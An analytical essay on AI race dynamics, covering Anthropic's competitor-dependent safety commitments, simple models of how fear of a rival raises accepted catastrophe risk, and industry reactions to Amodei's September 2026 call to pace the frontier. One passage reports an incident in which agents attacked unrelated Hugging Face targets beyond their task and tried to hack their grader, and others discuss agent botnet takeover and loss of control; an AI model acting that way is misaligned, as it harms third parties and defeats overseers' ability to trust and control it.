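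The EU's Code is stronger than a company's own framework in one respect, because a developer has committed to act if it finds the risk unacceptable. The developer must also give the EU's AI Office its framework and any updates, so it cannot quietly drop a criterion when a rival behaves badly. But the Code does not set a maximum probability of catastrophe, and the developer writes its own criteria. It could still try to justify a looser criterion by arguing that its competitors' models already create the same danger.

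### Would a lone pause make the world safer?

The companies' main defence is that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers will be left in the lead. The invented example partly supports this, because one developer dropping out lowers the risk only from 10% to 9%. If that developer also makes its rivals safer, dropping out might increase the risk.

Amodei thinks Anthropic makes its rivals safer through what he calls a "race to the top". When people join the company because of some responsible practice, he tells them to explain this to the employers they turned down. He wrote in November 2026 that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. On this account, a company has influence only if talented people want to work there, so it needs to stay near the front of the field.

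But Amodei admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This weakens the case, because a calculation of marginal risk usually treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. If Anthropic's releases lead rivals to hurry, the risk Anthropic adds includes part of the risk from those rivals' models. A company that counts its good influence on rivals should also count this effect.

The defence also sets no limit on the risk a company may accept. In the example, stopping alone lowers the risk by one percentage point whether the total is 10% or 50%, so a company that accepts the argument at 10% has the same reason to continue at 50%. Amodei promised in an essay to stop if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which would provide a limit. But version 3.4 of the policy, which he and the board control, sets no level of absolute risk at which Anthropic must stop regardless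 of what its competitors do.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) criticizes the plan on different grounds. It describes Anthropic's actual strategy as racing to the most capable AI the company thinks it can control, then using all of its lead time for alignment research before going further. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, the promise to delay while ahead would give researchers very little time, and it would stop applying just when their work became most important.

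The weakness of Anthropic's policy is that the company itself decides whether it still has a lead, whether its competitors are safe enough and how much marginal risk is too much. None of this shows that Anthropic should have promised to pause for ever while others carried on. A promise that nobody expects a company to keep is not worth much either, and the disclosure rules at least require Anthropic to admit when it is relying on its competitors' behaviour.

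### Anthropic reaches its threshold

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for automated AI research under the new rules. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this determination on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

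A company can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, making two years' progress in one. This speedup must also plausibly be due in large part to AI doing the research, and seem likely to lead to even faster progress. If models normally improved ninefold in a year, by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, they would have to improve about 81-fold in a year.

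In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures, according to Zinner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

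Anthropic had also revised the definition in April and July. In July it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but something else was keeping overall progress steady or slowing it. A company that defines its own thresholds can change its duties without amending the competitor clause. But Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after narrowing it, so the revision did not let it avoid the question for long.

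Under the policy in force until February 2026, AI that could dramatically accelerate AI development was also a threshold for stronger safeguards, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic has a duty to delay a highly capable model only if it can show that no competitor will soon have one, or has strong evidence that every competitor close to one is safe. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show the first. If it can show neither, it has no duty to delay when AI begins to speed up its own development.

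Anthropic nevertheless delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using any new frontier-advancing model for research on making later models more capable. These measures were more careful than its competitor commitments appear to have required, and they somewhat weakened its position in the race. But Anthropic could end both at any time, and a rival's progress would give it a reason to do so.

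## How can fear of a rival raise the risk a developer accepts?

A rival makes waiting look worse, which can raise the highest risk that a rational developer would accept. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be and which assumptions matter most.

### The limit with and without a rival

Suppose a developer could build a very powerful AI system now, with a chance p of causing a catastrophe. If a safe success is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, going ahead is worth 1 − p on average, or 0.9 if the risk is 10%.

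Without a rival, the developer can wait and do more safety work. Suppose waiting cuts the risk to 1% but reduces the benefit by 2% because it arrives later. Waiting is then worth 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97. Going ahead now is worth 1 − p, where p is the current risk, so the developer should go ahead only if p is below about 3%.

Now suppose that a rival will certainly win if the developer waits. The rival causes a catastrophe with probability q. If the rival succeeds safely, the developer counts the result as v, a number between 0 (as bad as a catastrophe) and 1 (as good as its own success). Waiting is worth (1 − q)v, so going ahead is better when:

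p < 1 − (1 − q)v

Suppose q is 10%. A developer that thinks the rival's safe success is almost as good as its own, with v at 0.9, would accept a risk of up to 19%. A developer that thinks it is only half as good, with v at 0.5, would accept up to 55%. The limit has risen from 3% to 55%, although a catastrophe counts as 0 throughout. The second developer could truthfully say that it fears catastrophe as much as ever and still go ahead with a more than 50% chance of causing one.

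The limit can be rearranged as q + (1 − q)(1 − v), where q is the danger that the rival would create anyway and the second term comes from disliking the rival's victory. When q is 10% and v is 0.5, the first term contributes 10 of the 55 percentage points and the second contributes 45. A developer that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would set v at 1. Its limit would then be 10%, so it would go ahead only if it was safer than its rival.

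So far the rival has been certain to win if the developer waits, which is a very strong assumption. Let r be the chance that the rival wins in that case. With probability 1 − r the developer still gets the 0.97 that waiting was worth without a rival. The limit becomes 1 − [r(1 − q)v + (1 − r) × 0.97]. With q at 10%, it takes these values:

| Chance that the rival wins if the developer waits (r) | Limit if v = 0.9 | Limit if v = 0.5 |
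|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 50% | 11% | 29% |
| 100% | 19% | 55% |

As r approaches zero, the limit returns to 3% however much the developer dislikes its rival. A delay shorter than the developer's lead should therefore not raise the limit, because the rival can't win in that time. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slower pace fits this reasoning, because he limited the slowdown by the size of the US lead. A developer that cites China as a reason to accept more risk needs to say how long a delay it is considering and how likely China would be to overtake it in that time.

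### When the rival makes the same calculation

The formula treats the rival's carelessness as fixed, but the rival may be making the same calculation. Suppose both sides set v at 0.5 and each takes as much risk as its limit allows. The developer's 55% becomes the q in the rival's calculation, which gives the rival a limit of 78%. That in turn raises the developer's limit to 89%, and the two limits keep climbing towards 100%, although a real developer would take less risk than its limit if it could win that way.

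*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. If it fails, it causes a disaster that leaves everyone with a payoff of 0.

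A team values its own success at 1 and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward that team, so an enmity of 0.5 corresponds to v = 0.5 in the formula above. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

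The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when the maximum capability is 1. At that value, the largest possible advantage in capability equals what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
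| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

These percentages come from a deliberately simple model, in which each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount, and they are not forecasts. The comparisons are more useful. Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and more teams usually increase it. The danger also falls if capability matters more, because a team then gains less by reducing safety. If capability hardly matters, the teams take no precautions.

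The researchers were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, not even their own. If the maximum capability is 2 and two teams have enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is zero when they know neither team's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. Two teams that know they are nearly level both have a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

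In the model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity (how much it minds losing), up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 1, the leader runs a 75% risk of disaster. Halving its enmity or doubling its lead would cut the risk to 50%. This supports the idea that a lead allows more caution, but the leader also becomes more careful if it minds losing less.

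*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies going from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. When they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures that Gan took from a published scenario. If they all followed the research spending rule that maximised their joint payoff, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. The model doesn't require the companies to be in different countries, so these numbers suggest that a race could be very dangerous even without a foreign rival.

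### What rivals know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the model more realistic by adding luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the one with the better performance usually wins but can lose. In the paper, a race is more "decisive" if a small advantage is more likely to bring victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few corners on safety is more likely to change the result.

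Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only in a highly decisive race, where luck has little effect on who wins. In less decisive races, openness reduces the danger on average, since a state that learns it is far behind may stop cutting corners on safety. So it is hard to say whether American and Chinese developers should reveal how advanced they are, because openness might reduce the danger if one side is clearly ahead but increase it if the race is close.

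Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The build-up continued despite the better information, and the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965.

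The atomic bomb is a similar case. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. In the formula's terms, he had overestimated r. They also note that the Manhattan Project continued to take unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it, but they do show that fear of a rival can persist after the evidence no longer supports it.

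The researchers also suppose that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy therefore takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. An American developer could use this to justify taking more risk against China than against a British company. But the result depends on China being less worried about a disaster, which can't be determined from the model.

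*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some experimental evidence of how people behave in such races. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps, but unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

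Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. This fits the idea that a rival can change how much risk people take without changing their general willingness to take risks.

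However, the researchers had not planned the analyses of opponents' choices and race position before collecting the data, and the effect of position was statistically weak in some of them. Also, unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them. If a setback hurt everyone, people might be more careful, or they might be less careful because others would share the harm.

### Is racing really in a country's interest?

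If AI escapes human control, it harms everyone, whichever country built it. This shared danger can encourage racing. Suppose the risk is the same whoever builds the system, so that q equals p. Going ahead is then worth 1 − p, and waiting is worth (1 − p)v. As long as v is below 1 and p is below 100%, going ahead is better however large the risk is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model with this kind of result, in which players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

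This calculation again assumes that the rival will certainly build the system if the developer waits. The assumption fails if the rival would also prefer to wait. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China are in this position with superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at almost every mental task. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

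A race with China would carry three dangers. The first is war, because a country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centres before the project was finished. The second is loss of control. An AI system powerful enough to defeat the Chinese military would also threaten the United States if it escaped, and the system would probably have to improve very quickly to become that powerful, leaving little time to work out how to control it. The third is that the few people in charge of a successful American system could use it to overpower American democracy. A race would make this more likely because the work would have to be fast and secret.

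The threat to democracy also undermines the formula's assumption that the developer's own safe success is worth 1. If people think a superintelligence under the control of a few Americans would be worth only 0.8, the limit in the example with v at 0.5 falls from 55% to 44%. If they set v at 0.9, they should not go ahead at any level of risk, because they value the rival's victory more than their own.

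Katzke and Futerman accept that fear of a rival can make a dangerous project rational. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers a Chinese victory no better than losing control. If the cost of delay is ignored, the formula puts the highest acceptable risk of losing control at 20%, so the United States goes ahead.

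Katzke and Futerman argue that both countries could do better by holding back together. Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarises their argument as "if we don't build it, then they will", and disputes it. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to.

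In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance that the other will too. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show why inspections might not have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman also think a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that are hard to hide. Anthropic was more pessimistic about detecting hidden training runs.

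Whether the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make their systems completely safe. In one version, the states are equally capable, luck plays a small part and the loser gets nothing from the winner's success. The paper's formulas then imply that the outcome depends on v, which is how bad a state considers a catastrophe compared with losing. If v is below about 0.61, the states race. If it is between about 0.61 and 0.90, they are in a trust dilemma, where each should pause only if its rival does. Once v reaches about 0.90, a state should pause even if its rival races.

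The danger of AI may also make companies slow down in their own interest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms whose profits grow as their AI improves, until a disaster ends the profits of both. The chance of disaster rises when AI gets ahead of safety research. Suppose each firm's profits would grow 10 percentage points a year faster if both raced than if neither did, and 20 points faster if it raced against a racing rival than if it let that rival race alone. In the simplest version of the model, the firms can't sustain a slower pace if the risk of disaster is below 10% a year. Between 10% and 20%, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 20%, endless racing is no longer stable.

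These levels of risk are high partly because the firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted the harm to society would slow down more readily. In the model, secrecy also makes cooperation harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

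Racing can also change the probabilities used to justify it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too. This could raise both the rival's chance of winning and its chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of winning whether or not the developer hurries. Hurrying then gains nothing against the rival, and the developer's limit falls from 13% back to 3%. If hurrying also makes the rival more careless, raising q from 10% to 30%, the limit falls to about 0.5%.

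The value of v can't be calculated from a model, because it depends on how bad someone thinks life under the rival would be. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the small chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He would have put v very close to 1 even for Nazi Germany. Someone who thinks an authoritarian victory would be permanent might put it near 0. These are political judgements, and an AI company has no special expertise in making them. Its choice of v also affects people in countries such as India and Brazil, who may care much less than Americans about which country wins but would suffer equally if people lost control of AI.

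### Does a lead buy time for safety?

People who want the United States to race can answer, as Aschenbrenner did, that a comfortable lead leaves time for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that the least careful developers are also the fastest, which would make their answer stronger. If such a developer is close behind, stopping may let it win.

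Gan (2026) gives this answer some support in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In his model, the follower is six months behind and makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up. A leading country could therefore pause for longer than six months before its rival caught up. Both figures are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the real size of the lead is disputed.

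Gan puts the global chance of catastrophe at 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year and to 27% if both pause. If these numbers were right, the leader could gain almost all the safety benefit of a joint one-year pause without waiting for an agreement. However, Gan assumes here that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other country's AI. Without this assumption, even a two-year joint pause leaves the chance at 79%, because the follower must still complete its own dangerous development.

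Gan also finds that a rule limiting the risk a leading country takes each month can increase the danger to the world if the follower keeps racing, even though it reduces the danger from the leader's own AI. The rule slows the leader most near the end of the race, which gives the follower time to catch up when AI is at its most dangerous.

A large lead might also make a hostile rival more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models risky technology races between countries, finds that a country that is behind usually avoids using a dangerous technology until it catches up, if the two countries are only moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work which finds that a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high and reduces it when hostility is low. A bigger lead over China could therefore make China less likely to win but more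 likely to take desperate risks.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could keep a large lead without provoking a conflict. China will stay close behind if spies can steal American research, and it has more reason to attack if they can't. China might not attack if it thought it could still win the race, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time for safety. This argument depends on the assumption that the lead would bring a decisive military advantage, since China would have much less reason to attack over a lead that brought only commercial benefits.

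Even with a secure lead, a short delay may achieve little. In the first example, waiting cut the risk to 1%. If it cut the risk only to 8%, the developer would gain less by waiting, so the highest risk it would accept without a rival would be about 10% instead of 3%. The case for using a lead to work on safety therefore depends on showing what safety research could achieve in the time available.

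The argument that a lead gives developers time for safety work also limits how much extra risk the race can justify. If America is far enough ahead to spend six months on safety, fear of China is no reason to accept more risk to avoid a three-month delay. A developer can use the race to defend a higher risk limit only to the extent that it thinks the delay would let its rival win.

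## Why did the leading companies call for a slower pace in September 2026, and what limit did they set?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei turned this reasoning into a public proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but only as far as America's lead over China allowed. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm it. He was not proposing to halt training or technical progress.

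### Amodei's position earlier in the year

In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would continue if democracies held back. He expected at most a slight moderation, which America could achieve by denying China chips and using some of the time gained to build AI more carefully. In a February interview with The New York Times, he discussed a verified slowdown by both sides.

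In May, Anthropic was still mainly concerned with staying ahead of China. It published two scenarios for the rivalry in 2028, in which it wrote that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". It thought democracies already had a substantial lead in computing power, so their main task was "to avoid squandering our advantage".

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June essay, Amodei called for regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if the tests showed unacceptable risks. The proposal was much closer to what Anthropic had requested in 2023 than to its 2025 advice to the White House.

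Amodei said the evidence had changed. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws might have missed the most serious ones. Anthropic had therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI posed a real threat to cybersecurity, and he believed biological risks might soon follow. This account is somewhat oversimplified, since Anthropic had already asked for compulsory outside testing and a halt above a risk threshold in June 2023.

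Amodei did not yet ask the industry to slow down. Anthropic offered that same month to pause, but only if other frontier developers verifiably paused too. Amodei still thought falling behind would be disastrous. He compared a country without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He again wanted a coalition of democracies that would deny chips to adversaries.

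### Two reasons to slow down

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting more caution, neither of them about China. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems if left unchecked.

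His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face that summer. A large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the grader, the system scoring their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

Amodei argued that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

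He also said he had not supported the pause that thousands of people called for in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. He believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

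This is a reason to accept less risk than before, because a developer should accept less danger today if waiting would remove more of it, as the earlier calculation showed. Amodei claimed both that the danger had grown and that waiting had become more useful. Either would favour a slower pace, even if his view of China stayed the same.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, four days before the essay appeared, and wrote in public posts that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and said that many executives expressed more fear in private than in the press. The posts appear in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Axios did not think Amodei's essay was necessarily a direct response, but it appeared while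 members of Congress were demanding action.

### The three steps

Amodei's plan had three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
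2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not other companies did. But that step concerns inspection, and a company could admit evaluators without slowing down. Amodei did not promise that Anthropic would slow down on its own. He thought some forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

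After the essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to countries such as China, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). She also asked for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones.

### The limit set by the lead

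Amodei wrote that how far democracies can slow down "will be limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian governments, above all China's. If American companies slowed down by more than that lead, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a significant risk to national security. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the passage.

In January he had cited China as a reason why a substantial slowdown was impossible, but in September he treated it as the limit on how long the slowdown could last. He had suggested using a lead to work on safety in April 2025 and again in January, and now he wanted companies to start doing so.

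The size of the American lead limits the total delay that companies can accept before China catches up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American companies are 12 months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If the Americans slow to half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, and China catches up after 24 months. If they slow to three-quarters speed, China catches up after 48 months. In both cases, the Americans end up 12 months behind where they would have been at full speed, so they can choose between a sharp slowdown and a longer, gentler one. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, so a 12-month lead would cover only the lower end of that range.

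His wording leaves some doubt about how much of the lead he would give up. Taken literally, it would let American companies slow down until China drew level. But he also wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that Reuters understood him to mean that democracies should slow down only as far as they could while staying ahead. If America must keep its whole 12-month lead, it can slow down only as much as China does.

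That is why restrictions on China are important to the plan. Amodei wanted tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He also wanted companies to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them has the model. If these measures slowed China by six months, American companies could slow down by six months without losing any of their lead.

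The rule lets a country delay only for as long as its lead lasts, and doesn't require it to stop if the risk is still too high by then. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% today and every six months of safety work would halve it. A country that spent its whole lead on safety work would go ahead at a risk of 20% if it had no lead, 10% if it was six months ahead, and about 1% if it was two years ahead. The risk it accepts therefore depends on how close its rival is. Anthropic's safety policy works in a similar way, because the company's promise to delay applies only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

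Two months later, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise would supply the missing limit, but it conflicts with the September rule if America's lead runs out before anyone knows how to make AI safe. Anthropic might then have to stop, even though under the September rule America should not slow down any further.

Amodei's reasons for fearing a Chinese lead match the two parts of the earlier formula. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", which is a claim about q, the chance that the rival causes a catastrophe. He added that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. This is a reason to set a low v, the value of the rival's safe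 success.

The first claim fits badly with the rest of the essay. The incident that alarmed Amodei happened at an American company, and he said milder ones had occurred across the industry, so American developers were not preventing all of these risks. Chinese developers may be less careful, but he would need evidence about their practices to show it. The second claim does not depend on how careful Chinese developers are.

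Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued. But he objected that Amodei had not said what a country must lead in, by how much or for how long, before a better model gives it military domination. He also thought Amodei contradicted himself in the essay by warning that AI might escape human control while assuming that it would obey whichever government had it first. He added that a very large American lead might convince Beijing that it was running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was meant to prevent.

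Amodei set stricter conditions for the third step, coordination with China. He wanted strict verification in any agreement, because China could gain a geopolitical advantage if America greatly restricted its own AI in the expectation that China would do the same, and China did not. He also thought a global slowdown should preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, at least in the near term, as 观察者网 reported. It would be hard to persuade China to accept this, since it would have to agree to remain behind. China's foreign ministry criticised his proposals within two days, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

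On 13 September he told CBS that everyone should eventually agree on a speed limit for AI, but that each side wanted to get ahead because the military advantage was so great. He did not know whether an agreement was possible but thought countries should try.

### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed

Musk answered first, writing "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. This surprised people because he had stayed out of other recent industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. He didn't say which of the three steps he supported, and he promised nothing on behalf of SpaceXAI.

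Altman was more specific in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He called the first step, independent evaluators with employee-like access, "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. He did not mention the second or third step, or China, in the post.

In a longer response, reported in Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards, and said pacing did not mean stopping innovation. He warned against losing control of powerful systems, but also against letting a few organisations hold too much of AI's power.

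Hassabis replied that evening that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through. He linked it to Google DeepMind's recent proposal for a body to set standards across the industry. He endorsed the direction but did not commit to admitting evaluators or slowing down.

Four rivals had now agreed in public that the industry should go more slowly, which was new. But only Anthropic and OpenAI had made a specific promise, which was to let outsiders watch. None of the three replies mentioned the limit based on America's lead. Musk's reply could be read as agreeing with the whole essay, but it would be an overstatement to say that the industry had adopted Amodei's rule.

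### Objections to slowing down

Trump rejected a slowdown the next day. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted it to stay ahead, because whoever won AI would win. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported his complaint that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. Elliot Leavy sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), an opinion piece for the British site UnHerd.

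Before anyone objected that a slowdown would put China ahead, Amodei had set a limit meant to prevent that. If American companies really slow down by less than their lead, the slowdown cannot by itself let China pass them. Anyone who still objects has to argue that the lead is smaller than Amodei thinks, that nobody can measure it well enough to know when to speed up again, or that it is too valuable to give up any of it. Trump's remarks suggest the last argument. The measurement problem is more serious, because companies would have to notice the lead shrinking in time to act.

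David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, also warned that a slowdown would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. But the same evening he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an industry shaping the rules for its own benefit) or a stunt for the election season. He also argued that giving up some performance for reliability was good business.

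Sacks's two arguments are in tension. If slowing down helps China, it does so whether the companies act voluntarily or under a law. His challenge is still fair to companies that say their products might kill everyone. Anthropic says that pausing alone would only change who leads. That is a weaker objection to a small delay than to a full pause, because a company that is ahead can delay briefly and stay ahead.

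### Objections that the steps are too weak

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. He blamed a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and noted that Anthropic was winning. He thought the industry could not be trusted to restrain itself.

Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The best point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) is that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can seriously penalize a bank that ignores them. An evaluator whom a company has invited in can report a problem but can't make the company fix it. Amodei partly anticipated this by asking governments to require the same access at other companies, but access alone would not give evaluators the power to stop anything.

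In a comment on Amodei's essay, the education writer Stephen Downes doubted that the measures matched the danger. His worry is reasonable, because Amodei thought a group of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The two steps that would slow development needed cooperation from rivals and governments, which could easily take longer.

### The summit and the Accord

In September 2026, Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit, and the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei applauded this in a footnote in November. A hotline could help in an emergency like the Hugging Face attack, because one government could warn the other that runaway agents were responsible before the other mistook the incident for a deliberate assault. But the hotline does not limit how fast either country develops AI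 or let either check the other's training runs, so most of Amodei's third step remained undone.

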